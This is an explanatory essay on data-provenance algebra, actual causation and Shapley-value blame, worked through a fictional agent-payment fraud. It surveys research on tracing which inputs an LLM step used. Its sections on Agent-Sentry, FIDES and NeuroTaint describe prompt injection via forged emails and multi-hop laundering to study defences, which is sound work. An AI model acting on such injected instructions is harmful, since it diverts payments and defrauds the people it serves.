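Trust scores are not probabilities, which take more work to combine. Suppose that before the fraud, reviewer c had a 0.9 chance of approving a forgery like this one and d had a 0.8 chance. Evaluating c + d with ordinary addition gives 1.7, which is impossible for a probability. If the reviewers decide independently, the chance that neither approves is 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02, so the chance that at least one approves is 0.98. Ordinary addition double-counts the cases where both approve, which have a probability of 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72.

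Defining x + y as x + y − xy in ordinary arithmetic, which gives 0.98 here, breaks the distributive law. Suppose the intake agent passes on the forged details only half the time. Then a · (c + d) gives 0.5 · 0.98 = 0.49 as the chance of an approved forgery, but ac + ad combines 0.45 and 0.40 into 0.67. The correct answer is 0.49, because both derivations depend on the same intake agent and fail together when it fails. The second calculation treats them as if each had its own intake agent.

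The standard solution, which Green and colleagues fit into their framework, is to annotate rows with events instead of numbers. An event is the set of possible situations in which something holds. Union serves as + and intersection as ·, and these obey the semiring laws. The probability of the resulting event is calculated only at the end.

That final step can be slow. The obvious method checks every combination of inputs being present or absent, and 40 uncertain inputs have about a trillion combinations. *Provenance Circuits for Trees and Treelike Instances* (Amarilli, Bourhis and Senellart, 2015) shows that the calculation is tractable for a fixed query if the links between the data form something close to a tree.

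The payment case poses a harder problem because one supplier built both reviewers, so they were probably not independent. If d only approves what c approves, the chance of at least one approval is 0.9. If d tends to approve what c rejects, the chance could be as high as 1. The polynomial doesn't contain this information, so the investigator would need evidence about how the two reviewers' decisions are related.

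### Loops

A recorded run always ends, so its polynomial is finite, even if reviewer c sent the details back twice. Infinite sums appear when a question covers everything the system *could* do, or when a query has to follow links that form a cycle.

Suppose the company's rules let a reviewer send a change back any number of times. Write b for approving it immediately, s for one trip back to the intake agent, and x for getting it approved somehow. Then x = b + s · x, because the change either gets its approval now or goes round once and starts again. Substituting the right-hand side into itself over and over gives

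x = b + sb + s²b + s³b + …

With counting, every term is 1, so the total is infinite and has no value in the natural numbers. In *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog*, a study of a database language built on recursive rules, Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues (2022) explain that the usual definition works only in *ω-continuous* semirings, where a sum that keeps growing always has a limit and both operations respect such limits. Adding infinity to the natural numbers makes them ω-continuous, and Green and colleagues replace polynomials with *formal power series*, which can have infinitely many terms. The theory then works much as before, but learning that an outcome has infinitely many derivations does little to help an investigator.

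*Absorptive* semirings are more practical. They satisfy the extra law x + x · y = x, which means a derivation adds nothing if it contains a simpler one. The infinite sum above then simplifies to b. With trust scores of 0.9 for b and 0.8 for s, the terms are 0.9, 0.72, 0.576 and so on, and their maximum is 0.9. Going round the loop can only lower the trust or add hours. The valuations for trust, hours and clearance are absorptive, and only the one for counting isn't.

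Bourgaux and colleagues also study ways to reduce the set of derivations. One is to ignore any derivation in which a fact depends on itself. Another is to keep only the derivations with the fewest levels, as Soufflé, an engine for recursive rules, does. Either gives a finite count, but the count depends on the method, so an investigator who reports "two derivations" from a system with loops should say which method they used.

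Test output from 2026 shows that ProvSQL now evaluates recursive queries in absorptive semirings, but returns an error if the user asks for a count. Senellart had written in 2024 that ProvSQL couldn't handle recursive queries and probably wouldn't soon, because SQL forbids the necessary kind of aggregation inside recursion.

### Keeping the expression small

Even without loops, a polynomial can become very large when multiplied out. If a payment has to pass twenty checkpoints, each with two reviewers, and needs only one approval at each, the expression is (c₁ + d₁) · (c₂ + d₂) · … · (c₂₀ + d₂₀). It has forty variables, but multiplying it out produces 2²⁰ terms, more than a million.

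Software can avoid multiplying out the expression by storing it as a *provenance circuit*, a graph without loops whose starting points are the inputs and whose other nodes, or *gates*, each apply + or ·. Results that depend on the same intermediate step all link to one gate, so the expression for that step is stored only once. Software evaluates the circuit by working up from the inputs and calculating each gate once. The provenance graph of a run needs only + and · labels to become a circuit.

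Senellart reports that ProvSQL's developers have tried three ways of storing the circuit. They first used a table in the same database, which was extremely slow because every query caused a burst of updates. They then moved the circuit into the database's shared memory, which was faster, but the space was limited and the circuit wasn't stored permanently. For an investigation, losing the circuit at a restart would have been the worst of these problems. The developers now keep it in files on disk that a single process reads and writes.

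### Lipstick and the closed module

Everything so far assumes that somebody can see how each step combines its inputs. *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues, 2012) applies semirings to workflows, where that assumption is often false. A workflow is a chain of program modules that pass data to each other, much like the chain of agents in the payment case. Earlier provenance systems for workflows mostly treated each module as a black box and recorded that every output depended on every input. Amsterdamer and colleagues' system, Lipstick, instead uses modules written in Pig Latin, a language for processing large data sets. Its operations are close enough to database queries for the semiring rules to apply.

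Lipstick builds a graph whose nodes have labels such as + and ·. It gives each run of a module its own node and multiplies that node with the run's inputs and outputs. This is why the payment polynomial has letters for the agents a and p as well as for the email. A module can keep data between runs, and Lipstick treats that data as input too, so an old entry can appear in the provenance of a new result.

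The running example is a group of car dealerships. A buyer asks for a Honda Civic, and each dealership checks how many it has, looks at its past sales and bids, and makes an offer. Another module then picks the lowest offer. In the test with 20,000 cars and up to 10,000 runs of the workflow, a particular sale depended on about 415 of the stored rows, roughly 2 per cent, and on two of the users' inputs. A black-box record would have tied each sale to all 20,000 rows and all 10,000 inputs.

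The extra detail slowed the workflow down. With ten bids per dealership, one run took 7 seconds on average instead of 2.7, and with a hundred bids it took 11.9 seconds instead of 3.8. A second set of workflows, based on Arctic weather stations, slowed down by only 16.5 to 35 per cent, so the slowdown depends heavily on what the modules do. Answering questions afterwards was fast, and working out the effect of deleting an item usually took less than a millisecond.

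Users can also choose how much of the graph to see. ZoomOut hides the inside of a module but leaves its inputs and outputs visible, and ZoomIn restores the inside. In the payment case, an investigator could view the inside of the reviewer modules and keep the inside of everything else hidden. ZoomOut has to hide all of a module's runs at once because they may share stored data.

Investigators can't inspect the internal steps of some functions. In the dealership example, a function called calcBid computes the price of a car. Because calcBid is written outside Pig Latin, Lipstick represents it as a single node linked to every input, so that step still has only a black-box record.

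The difficulty comes when somebody deletes an input. In Lipstick's rule for deletions, a node labelled · disappears as soon as one of its inputs does, but a black-box node disappears only when *all* its inputs are gone. The rule treats a black-box function as if any one of its inputs were enough to produce an output. When Amsterdamer and colleagues delete one of the two Civics in a dealership, the bid survives, and they conclude that the bid doesn't depend on that car, meaning that a bid would still exist. Its price might well have been different with one Civic in stock instead of two, and only running calcBid again would show that. They acknowledge that a graph after a deletion may not match any possible run.

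The rule can give a clearly wrong answer when applied to the payment. The intake agent is a language model, so its internal workings are at least as opaque as calcBid's. It read both the forged email and the company's standing instructions. If the investigator records the agent as a black box with these two inputs and then deletes the email, the instructions remain, so the agent's node remains, and so do the bank details, the approvals and the transfer. The calculation therefore implies that the fraudster would have got the money without sending the email.

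The polynomial pae(c + d) avoids this because it multiplies a by e, which assumes that the agent couldn't have produced the new bank details without the email. This is a safe assumption here because the agent could hardly have guessed the fraudster's account number. Labeling every closed step with · would be much less safe. If reviewer c had ten documents in its context, all ten would count as necessary for its approval, including the ones it ignored.

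## Why a language model step weakens the algebra

Every database operation in the algebra has a known meaning. For example, setting one factor of a join's product to 0 correctly predicts that the joined row will disappear. A language model step has no such rule. The model may use all of its context, one sentence of it or none, and the trace doesn't show which. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) therefore works backwards from the finished answer instead of trying to follow provenance through the model as a database would.

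### Multiplying everything in the context

An investigator who wants a polynomial anyway could assume that the model needed everything it read. Suppose three agents work in a row and each reads 40 passages, with the second and third agents counting the previous agent's output as one of their 40. The first output gets a product of 40 letters. Each later agent multiplies this by 39 new ones, so the final output has the annotation

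x₁ · … · x₄₀ · y₁ · … · y₃₉ · z₁ · … · z₃₉

This is one term with 40 + 39 + 39 = 118 sources. Setting any of them to 0 makes the whole product 0, so all 118 look equally decisive. If one of the first agent's passages was a cookie notice from a web page, the calculation implies that the final output couldn't have existed without that notice. Adding the letters instead would repeat the error from Lipstick's black-box rule, under which deleting the forged email changed nothing.

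Security researchers have the same problem with *information-flow control*, which attaches labels such as "secret" or "untrusted" to data and tracks them as software processes it. A step that combines several inputs gives its output the most restrictive of their labels, much like the clearance valuation applied to a product. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the spread of labels through language models an open problem and concludes that, for now, we can only assume the output carries the labels of all the inputs. According to *Sightline* (2026), a study of programs that call language models, this assumption never misses a flow of data but also gives outputs the labels of data they never used. This over-labeling is usually called *label creep*.

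Label creep is more tolerable in security than in an investigation. A company can accept some false alarms to keep secrets from leaking, but a list of all 118 sources doesn't help an investigator work out which ones mattered.

### When no polynomial fits

For some model steps, every polynomial is wrong. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user authorises two bags for a trip, but the agent's context also contains an out-of-date preference for four. The agent, running on a small open model, chooses two. Without the user's authorisation, it chooses four. When the old preference is removed as well, it chooses two again.

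A polynomial can't reproduce this. If + means "or" and · means "and", removing inputs can stop an outcome from being derivable, but removing more inputs can never bring it back. Write u for the user's authorisation and s for the stale preference, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Assuming that the agent also chooses two bags when only the stale preference is missing, the expression for "two bags" in ordinary arithmetic is

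1 − s + u · s

This gives 1 with both present, 0 with only s present, and 1 with neither. The stale preference pushes the agent away from the right answer unless the authorisation is there to cancel it. Expressing this requires subtraction, which semirings don't have.

Liao and colleagues calculate expressions of this kind from a model's scores. If v(Z) is the model's score for an action when the context contains only the items in the set Z, the joint effect of a set B is

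I(B) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |Z|) · v(Z), summed over all subsets Z of B

This takes the score for the whole set and subtracts the effects of its smaller subsets. If we score two bags as 1 and four as 0, and leave the rest of the context unchanged, the stale preference has an effect of −1 and the pair has a joint effect of +1, which are the coefficients in the expression above.

Liao and colleagues tested how often four open models behave like this, using 450 tasks, each with eight removable pieces of context. In 2.4 per cent of about 12,000 comparisons, the model was right with the full context, wrong after losing one valid piece of evidence, and right again after also losing all the conflicting evidence it wasn't authorised to use. They deliberately put conflicting evidence into the tasks, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

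Lin and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in questions about documents. They started with a small set of sentences that was enough to produce the model's answer, then added other sentences from the same document at random. On average, 88 to 94 per cent of the enlarged sets still gave the same answer, depending on which of three older OpenAI and Google models they used. A polynomial is therefore a decent approximation for simple questions, but it is wrong often enough that an investigator can't assume it holds in a given case.

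### Carrying trust labels through the run

One way to shorten the list of 118 sources is to keep only those that matter for trust. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), starts from the cautious rule and gives each response the labels of every message and tool description in the context. The paper also mentions an alternative from Siddiqui and colleagues, who work out which messages influenced a response and then generate the response again from those messages alone. The shorter list is then what the model received on the second call. However, the choice of messages might still depend on the ones left out, and the company has to do this during the run because an investigator who arrives later can't.

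*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) instead traces each argument of a tool call separately. For example, the account number, amount and reference in a payment call may all come from different places. Agent-Sentry records each argument's value, the earlier calls or user request that supplied it, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. It does this to catch *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read.

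From these edges, Agent-Sentry calculates an "untrusted hop depth", the longest unbroken chain of untrusted retrievals behind a value. For an argument with a set of sources S, depth(S) is the largest of the following values over all the sources in S:

- 0, if the source is the user's request or a trusted tool
- 1 + the largest depth among that call's own arguments, if the source is an untrusted retrieval tool

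An argument with no sources has depth 0. In the fictional payment fraud, an account number copied from the forged email has depth 1. If the email had instead contained only a link, and the agent had copied the number from the linked web page, the depth would be 2. Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of 2 or more as a sign that an injection has been laundered through several sources.

The formula works like a valuation in a semiring where · is ordinary addition and + is the maximum. Each hop along a chain adds 1, and the result is the length of the longest chain. The formula treats sources that the agent used together as alternatives. This is fine for finding the longest chain, but would be a mistake if the question were whether the payment needed both sources.

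The depth is one of 17 features that a classifier can use to allow a call, block it or mark it as unclear. The system checks unclear calls against a list of known argument values and then, if necessary, has a language model judge them. Sequeira and colleagues report that Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3 per cent of successful injections and allows 95.1 per cent of harmless runs on two existing benchmarks, but they fitted the rules for that result on the same traces they used for the test. On held-out traces, the rule-based version blocked 93.2 per cent and allowed 87.1 per cent. The version with a trained classifier allowed only 69.1 per cent, which they attribute to having few harmless traces to learn from. These figures all measure whether the system stopped attacks, not whether its provenance edges were correct.

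The edges are probably the weakest part, because the agent itself reports where each argument came from. Agent-Sentry checks some of these reports against the text, for example by looking for a supposedly copied value in its supposed source. Sequeira and colleagues concede that this reduces the dependence on self-reports without removing it. Lin and colleagues tested self-reports more directly by asking models to list the sentences behind an answer and checking whether those sentences alone reproduced it. The listed sentences reproduced the answer in 65 per cent of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74 per cent for GPT-4o and 53 per cent for Gemini 2 Flash. These are poor results for something meant to serve as evidence, even though tracing an account number is easier than explaining an answer about a legal contract.

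Trust labels also wouldn't have distinguished the forgery from a real change of bank details, because a genuine email from the cleaning contractor would have given the account number the same depth of 1. Sequeira and colleagues say that their judge can't reliably block a fake invoice that looks just like a real one except for the attacker's account number, an attack almost identical to the payment fraud.

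### Looking for copied text

Another way to find out what an agent used is to look for its sources in its output. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, do this with NeuroTaint, which examines a trace after the run. It looks for four kinds of match between a source and a later action:

1. a unique code that the software planted in the source
2. shared wording
3. similar meaning, measured by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about
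4. similar meaning to one small part of a long source

If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action without the source.

Cai and colleagues tested this on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, half of which they designed to have a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms:

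| Main evidence of the flow | Scenarios | Flows found |
|---|---|---|
| planted code | 15 | 15 |
| shared wording | 45 | 45 |
| same meaning in other words | 85 | 75 |
| one part of a long source | 15 | 15 |
| influence on the decision, with no matching content | 40 | 37 |

FIDES, the baseline, found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms, so it did about as well as chance. The comparison seems a little unfair, because FIDES is built to enforce rules about where data may go, and a permitted path from a source to an action is not evidence that anything travelled along it. FIDES also raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which may reflect how it was set up there more than how well trust labels work.

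In the payment case, text matching would easily connect the fraudster's account number in the payment call to the forged email. It would not connect the reviewers' approvals to the email, because the word "approved" has no content in common with it. Text matching also can't identify which of two identical sources the agent copied. If the email had an invoice attached with the same account number, both would match. Most of NeuroTaint's false alarms came from outputs that were only on the same topic as the source, or that the model could have produced from general knowledge. The planted code avoids these mistakes, but someone has to plant it before the run.

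The score of 37 out of 40 for hidden influence is weaker evidence than it seems that the problem of the reviewers has been solved. The published prompt gives a language model two versions of the context and has it predict whether the agent would still act. The result is one model's prediction of what another would do, with a confidence score that the first model also generated.

The test's labels are another complication because they describe what Cai and colleagues intended each scenario to do. NeuroTaint found 93.5 per cent of flows in the main results, which used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, but only 54.7 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues explain that stronger models may stop an attack before it reaches the sensitive action, leaving no flow to find. The lower figure therefore reflects both flows that NeuroTaint missed and attacks that the agent stopped.

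### Scores from inside the model

Someone with access to the model's internals can measure how sensitive its output is to each passage. *GIF* (2026), short for Geometric Information Flow, slightly changes the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and measures how far the probabilities of the possible outputs shift. A passage that barely shifts them carries little information into the output. Each passage gets its own score instead of sharing one label with the whole context, which could greatly shorten the list of 118 sources.

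The difficulty is deciding which inputs to discard. *Sightline* warns that a faint signal can hide a real dependency, and that it is unclear which evidence about a model's internal computation can be used to bound the flow. Any method that discards inputs should therefore be published with an estimate of how often it misses one that mattered. This seems right for an investigation too, since a supplier will want to know how often the method attributes an outcome to the wrong passage.

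A passage can also affect the scores without changing what the agent does. Liao and colleagues added statements that competed with the correct action and labelled their source as trusted or untrusted. The untrusted versions lowered the model's score for the correct action by about half as much as the trusted versions did. But switching the label changed the agent's action in only 5.4 per cent of cases, and in 1.7 per cent when the statement instead supported the correct action. When relabelling a competing statement from trusted to untrusted did change the action, it usually corrected a wrong one, so the models did partly discount untrusted sources.

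Scores are still useful for deciding what to test first. Liao and colleagues removed the unauthorised evidence from contexts that had already lost a valid item, and checked whether the action changed. Given one case where it changed and one where it didn't, the size of the effect on the score correctly identified the case where it changed about 85 per cent of the time.

These methods need the model's weights or at least its probabilities for each token. For closed models, Liao and colleagues could use only weaker substitutes. In the payment case, an investigator would need help from the supplier that built both reviewers, and that supplier has good reasons to refuse.

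### Removing passages and running the step again

The most direct test is to take passages out of the context and call the model again. (Re-running everything that followed is a bigger job, and comes later.) Lin and colleagues call a subset of the text a *verifiable provenance* if the same model gives an equivalent answer from that subset alone. It is *minimal* if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer. Their software, BLIP, searches for a minimal set in two stages:

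1. It divides the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance to the question and answer, and adds them in that order until the model gives the original answer. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a binary search.
2. It removes sentences from the result in batches of one, two, four and so on for as long as the answer survives, going back to one after a failure. It repeats this until it can't remove any single sentence.

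On five document collections with 500 questions each, BLIP's minimal sets contained roughly 3 to 11 per cent of the text. Finding a set cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question. On one collection, the obvious method of removing sentences one by one from the full text cost more than 100 times as much.

BLIP's sets always reproduce the answer because BLIP keeps only sets that do. Lin and colleagues ran a better test on two collections of tables where they knew which rows each answer needed. BLIP's sets always included the right rows, and in 96 to 100 per cent of cases they included nothing else. By comparison, choosing the most relevant 10 per cent of a document by embedding similarity reproduced the answer for only 49 to 78 per cent of questions, depending on the collection.

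In the algebra, a minimal set is one term of the polynomial. For a payment that needed one approval, a search like this might return the combination with reviewer c and leave out reviewer d. Lin and colleagues' method can also search for several minimal sets, but it isn't guaranteed to find them all. Removing one item at a time from the full context misses both reviewers, because each approval is enough without the other.

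Testing every subset would avoid both problems. Liao and colleagues did this with eight pieces of context, which took 256 prompts per task, but the 118 sources in the earlier example have about 3 × 10³⁵ subsets. For contexts with 12 or 16 pieces, Liao and colleagues first chose eight by testing pieces individually and in pairs. This kept 92 per cent of the unauthorised pieces they wanted to study in the 12-piece contexts and 88 per cent in the 16-piece contexts.

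A set can also be enough to produce an answer even if the model didn't use it. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, someone asks when a paper was published, and the model can give the correct year from a reference list entry for another paper with the same date. The problem is worse for averages. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the number 3 alone is a minimal provenance because it gives the same average. They recommend their method for questions that resemble ordinary database queries, such as extracting names or dates, and warn against relying on it for averages or for conditions like "at most three times".

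An approval fits the method poorly because it has so few possible values. If reviewer c approves nearly everything, it will approve even with the email removed, and the search will return an empty set. That result would be one of the most useful findings in the case, though the investigator might mistake it for a failure of the method.

### Where the algebra stays exact

Ordinary software runs between the model calls, and its steps still have known meanings:

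- A database query that an agent runs as a tool has the same provenance as any other query. Lin and colleagues recommend using SQL for questions with logical conditions, with the model only translating the question into a query.
- A rule in the payment software that one approval is enough gives c + d.
- A permission check multiplies by 1 if the action is allowed and by 0 if not.
- Code that passes values from one step to the next can carry annotations with them.

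*SPA* (2026) uses this last possibility. The agent's plan is a series of steps with named variables. Software goes through the steps in order and gives each one the combined label of its variables and the circumstances in which it runs. It allows a tool call only if the label satisfies the tool's policy. Anyone with the plan and the starting labels can reproduce the result.

Provenance for code is more exact when the code's execution is tracked more closely. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that records which files and network addresses a command read from. Every output gets the combined labels of all the inputs that may have influenced it. If a program reads two files and copies only one, its output therefore gets the same labels as if it had merged both. The code determines exactly which inputs affect the output, but Flowsh doesn't inspect it.

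An exact step, such as running a database query, can also depend on an inexact choice. If a model wrote the query, the algebra correctly shows which rows produced the result, but not why the model wrote a query for those rows.

The same applies to the polynomial pae(c + d). If the rule that one approval is enough exists only in the payment agent's written instructions, the plus sign is an estimate of how a language model would behave. The agent might have waited for both approvals, or paid without any.

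### Opaque nodes with estimated dependencies

The sensible compromise is a hybrid. The investigator uses the algebra for ordinary software and treats each model call as an opaque node, with one letter for its output and a separate list of what that output probably depended on. Suppose that code enforces the approval rule. With b for the bank details that the intake agent produced, p for the payment step, and c and d for the two approvals, the exact part is

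p · b · (c + d)

The rest goes in a table. These entries are made up for the fictional case:

| Output | Probably depended on | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| b | the forged email | the account number appears there and nowhere else in the context |
| c | the contractor's name | c refused in 16 of 20 re-runs without it |
| d | unknown | the supplier refused access |

If everything else stays the same, the payment would have gone through without c's approval, and that answer depends only on the exact part. Whether it would have gone through without the email also depends on the first row of the table, so that answer is only as reliable as the row. Wang and colleagues include an attribute for how each provenance record was produced, which is a natural place to record the basis.

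*PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) makes a similar separation in a mathematical design for systems that retrieve facts for language models. A fact is *base* (stated by an accepted source), *derived* from base facts by fixed rules, or a *hypothesis*. Semiring annotations record the derivations. No similarity score or statement by a model can turn a hypothesis into a derived fact. An investigator should follow the same rule, because an estimate is easily mistaken for a fact once several later steps rely on it. The rule doesn't help with a source like the forged email, because the paper's guarantee assumes that the base facts are true.

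For the three agents in a row, the hybrid produces a long list of the 118 sources that could have contributed and a list, which might be much shorter, of those the tests suggest were used. If the tests suggest that the first agent used five passages, the second used three and the first agent's output, and the third used two and the second agent's output, the short list has 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 sources. The other 108 are less likely to have mattered, but the tests haven't ruled them out. If each test catches a real dependency nine times out of ten, and the misses are independent, the probability of catching a real chain through all three agents is 0.9³, or about 0.73. More than a quarter of such chains would be missing from the short list, so the investigator has to keep the long one as well.

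## From a list of inputs to causes and degrees of responsibility

A list of the sources that probably fed into an outcome doesn't show which of them made a difference, or how much. Research on *actual causation* provides tools for working this out. It studies the causes of one particular event rather than the usual causes of events like it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave the best-known mathematical definition, and Hana Chockler and Halpern added a score for how much each cause mattered. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) applied both ideas to databases.

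An input is a *but-for cause* if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it. Neither reviewer in the fictional payment fraud meets this test. Meliou and colleagues get round the problem by letting the investigator remove some other inputs first:

1. The investigator divides the inputs into *endogenous* ones, which are candidates for blame, and *exogenous* ones, which are fixed background.
2. An endogenous input is an *actual cause* if there is a set of other endogenous inputs (a *contingency set*) such that the outcome survives the removal of the whole set, but not the further removal of the input.
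3. If the smallest such set has k members, the input's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(1 + k). An input that isn't a cause scores 0.

A but-for cause needs no contingency set, so it scores 1.

Their example is a search of the film database IMDb for the genres of every film directed by somebody called Burton. The user has Tim Burton in mind and expects Fantasy and Horror, but the answer also includes Music and Musical. The lineage of those two genres has 137 rows, which is a lot to read through. The scores for Musical are more helpful:

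| Row | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| the film *Sweeney Todd* | 1/3 |
| the directors Tim, David and Humphrey Burton | 1/3 each |
| two films by David Burton | 1/4 each |
| three films by Humphrey Burton, including *Manon Lescaut* | 1/5 each |

*Sweeney Todd* is Tim Burton's only musical, so it becomes a but-for cause once the investigator removes David and Humphrey, and k is 2. *Manon Lescaut* becomes a but-for cause once the investigator removes the other two directors and Humphrey's other two musicals, so k is 4. The three director rows near the top also show that the search was ambiguous, which is probably what the user most needed to know.

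The payment's polynomial was pae(c + d). If we treat the forged email e as background, the intake agent a and the payment agent p each score 1, because removing either one stops the transfer. Removing reviewer c stops the transfer only if d has already been removed, so c scores 1/2, and d scores 1/2 for the same reason.

A shortcut for finding the actual causes is to set every background letter to 1, multiply out, and delete any term that contains all the letters of a smaller one. The letters that remain are the actual causes. With e as background, the payment gives pac + pad, so p, a, c and d are all actual causes.

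### What it costs to find them

Anyone can check four letters by hand, but a real record may have thousands of entries. Meliou and colleagues prove that for *conjunctive queries*, which look for rows that meet every condition on a list, the time needed to find the causes grows only polynomially with the size of the database. An ordinary SQL query can retrieve the causes. For arbitrary Boolean formulas the same problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the formula grows.

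Degrees of responsibility are harder to compute, because they depend on the *smallest* contingency set. Meliou and colleagues announced that, for every conjunctive query that uses each table only once, the problem is either solvable in polynomial time by reducing it to a maximum-flow problem, or NP-hard.

Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015), two of whom had worked on the earlier result, found in *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* that this result had classed some hard queries as easy. They replaced one of its conditions with a stricter one and added a new pattern, the *triad*. Roughly, a triad is three tables of candidates in which each pair is linked without going through the third. For example, a query would contain a triad if it looked for an agent, a tool and a file using three tables that pair agents with tools, tools with files, and files with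 agents.

Freire and colleagues also study *resilience*, the smallest number of inputs whose removal would prevent the outcome. The payment has a resilience of 1, since removing the intake agent is enough. The approval on its own has a resilience of 2. Resilience may be enough for an operator who only wants to know how easily the outcome could have been stopped. For at least one query, it can be computed in polynomial time, while computing responsibility is NP-complete.

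Responsibility is often hard to compute for agent traces. Following a message through two hand-offs means using the table of messages twice, a *self-join*, and Meliou and colleagues found responsibility NP-hard in general for queries with self-joins. *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* (2019) proves that even resilience remains NP-complete for such queries when they contain a triad. These results describe how the worst case grows and don't rule out an exact answer for a single incident with a few dozen candidates.

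### Dividing the blame into shares

The payment's degrees of responsibility add up to 3, which is no help to an insurer who wants to divide 40,000 dollars. The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s for dividing what a team has earned, does produce shares. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time in a random order and crediting each with whatever changes when it arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With n inputs, and v(S) for the outcome when only the inputs in S are present, the value for input i is

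φ(i) = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over all sets S that don't contain i

With e as background, the payment has four candidates, which can arrive in 24 orders. Reviewer c makes a difference only if it arrives after a and p but before d. This happens in two orders (a, p, c, d and p, a, c, d), so c's value is 2/24, or 1/12. The same goes for d. The values must add up to 1, and a and p are interchangeable, so each gets half of the remainder, or 5/12.

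Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019) applied the Shapley value to database rows in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*. It appealed to them because Shapley had proved that only one formula meets a few reasonable conditions: renaming the inputs doesn't change their shares, the shares add up to the whole, and an input's share of two combined amounts is the sum of its shares of each.

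Shapley values also work for quantities, whereas the degree of responsibility is designed for outcomes that either happen or don't. In Livshits and colleagues' example database, one paper has 8 citations and three authors. Removing any one author leaves those citations in the total, so no author is a but-for cause of them, but each has a Shapley value of 8/3. An investigator could treat several fraudulent payments of different sizes in the same way.

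It is less clear that conditions for dividing earnings also suit dividing blame. Livshits and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet justified using one measure of contribution over another, and they base their case on Shapley's theorem and the wide use of his formula in other fields.

Exact Shapley values can also be slow to compute. For yes-or-no conjunctive queries that use each table once, Livshits and colleagues prove that the calculation takes polynomial time if the query is *hierarchical* and is intractable otherwise. A query is hierarchical if, for any two unknowns it searches for, the set of tables that mention one contains the set that mention the other, or the two sets have no table in common. Investigators would ask questions that fail this test, such as whether any agent with a known flaw called a compromised tool. The unknown agent and the unknown tool both appear in the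 table of calls, but only the agent appears in the table of flawed agents and only the tool appears in the table of compromised tools, so the two sets overlap and neither contains the other.

Livshits and colleagues show that random sampling can approximate the values with a guaranteed error bound. Deutch, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *Computing the Shapley Value of Facts in Query Answering*, consider this impractical because it means running the query so many times. They calculate the values from the provenance instead:

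1. They take the provenance of the answer as a formula of "and" and "or".
2. They convert it into a circuit in which the alternatives at each "or" can never both hold, and the parts of each "and" share no inputs. In the payment, "c or d" becomes "c, or d without c".
3. For each input, they count the sets of other inputs, size by size, that produce the answer with it and without it. The circuit makes this easy because the counts add at each "or" and multiply at each "and".
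4. They weight the counts with Shapley's formula.

Given the provenance, the exact method took 2.5 seconds or less for 98.67 per cent of the answers in tests on IMDb and 83.83 per cent on TPC-H, a standard benchmark for business databases. Most of the rest ran out of memory during the conversion, so more time wouldn't have helped much. For these cases, Deutch and colleagues wrote a rough method that ranks the inputs without calculating their values. It usually takes a few milliseconds and took at most 4 seconds. A ranking is enough to decide which logs to examine first, but not to divide damages.

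### Why the two measures disagree

In an example from Deutch and colleagues, flights with different Shapley values have the same degree of responsibility. The query asks whether it is possible to fly from the United States to France with at most one connection. A direct flight from New York to Paris has a Shapley value of about 0.41. Two flights into London and two from London to Paris have 0.11 each, and the two legs of a route through Munich have 0.08 each. All seven flights have a degree of responsibility of 1/4, because each becomes decisive only after three others are removed.

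The degree of responsibility depends on the fewest changes to what actually happened that would make an input decisive. A Shapley value averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could arrive, including many situations in which the outcome was impossible with or without that input. Reviewer c gets only 1/12 largely because, in most orders, a or p hasn't arrived when c does, so c's approval can't matter.

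*FunnelAudit* (2026), a study of why recommender systems include or leave out particular items, objects to averages because a change in a hypothetical situation where the actual outcome never occurred can't establish responsibility for that outcome. The study compared exact responsibility with Shapley values and with the *Banzhaf index*, which weights every combination of the other inputs equally instead of averaging over orders. (For the payment, with e as background, the Banzhaf values are 3/8 for a and p and 1/8 for c and d.) For included items, the input with the highest Shapley value was one of the responsible ones in 96 to 100 per cent of incidents, depending on the test, compared with 87 to 100 per cent for Banzhaf. For items left out, the top-ranked input could be a poor guide to responsibility even where Shapley values and responsibility correlated at 0.885.

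A Shapley value is a decent way to find a suspect, but an investigator who has to explain a particular payment should also give the contingency set. The other side can check and dispute a statement such as "Without d's approval, c's approval would have been decisive", but would find it hard to know what to do with a Shapley value of 1/12.

### Choosing what counts as background

Meliou and colleagues let the user decide what is endogenous. They suggest starting with everything as a candidate and narrowing down from there. That is harmless when somebody is exploring a film database, but in a dispute the choice can decide the result:

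| Fixed background | Measure | e | a | p | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| nothing | Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| e | responsibility | – | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| e | Shapley value | – | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| e, a and p | responsibility | – | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
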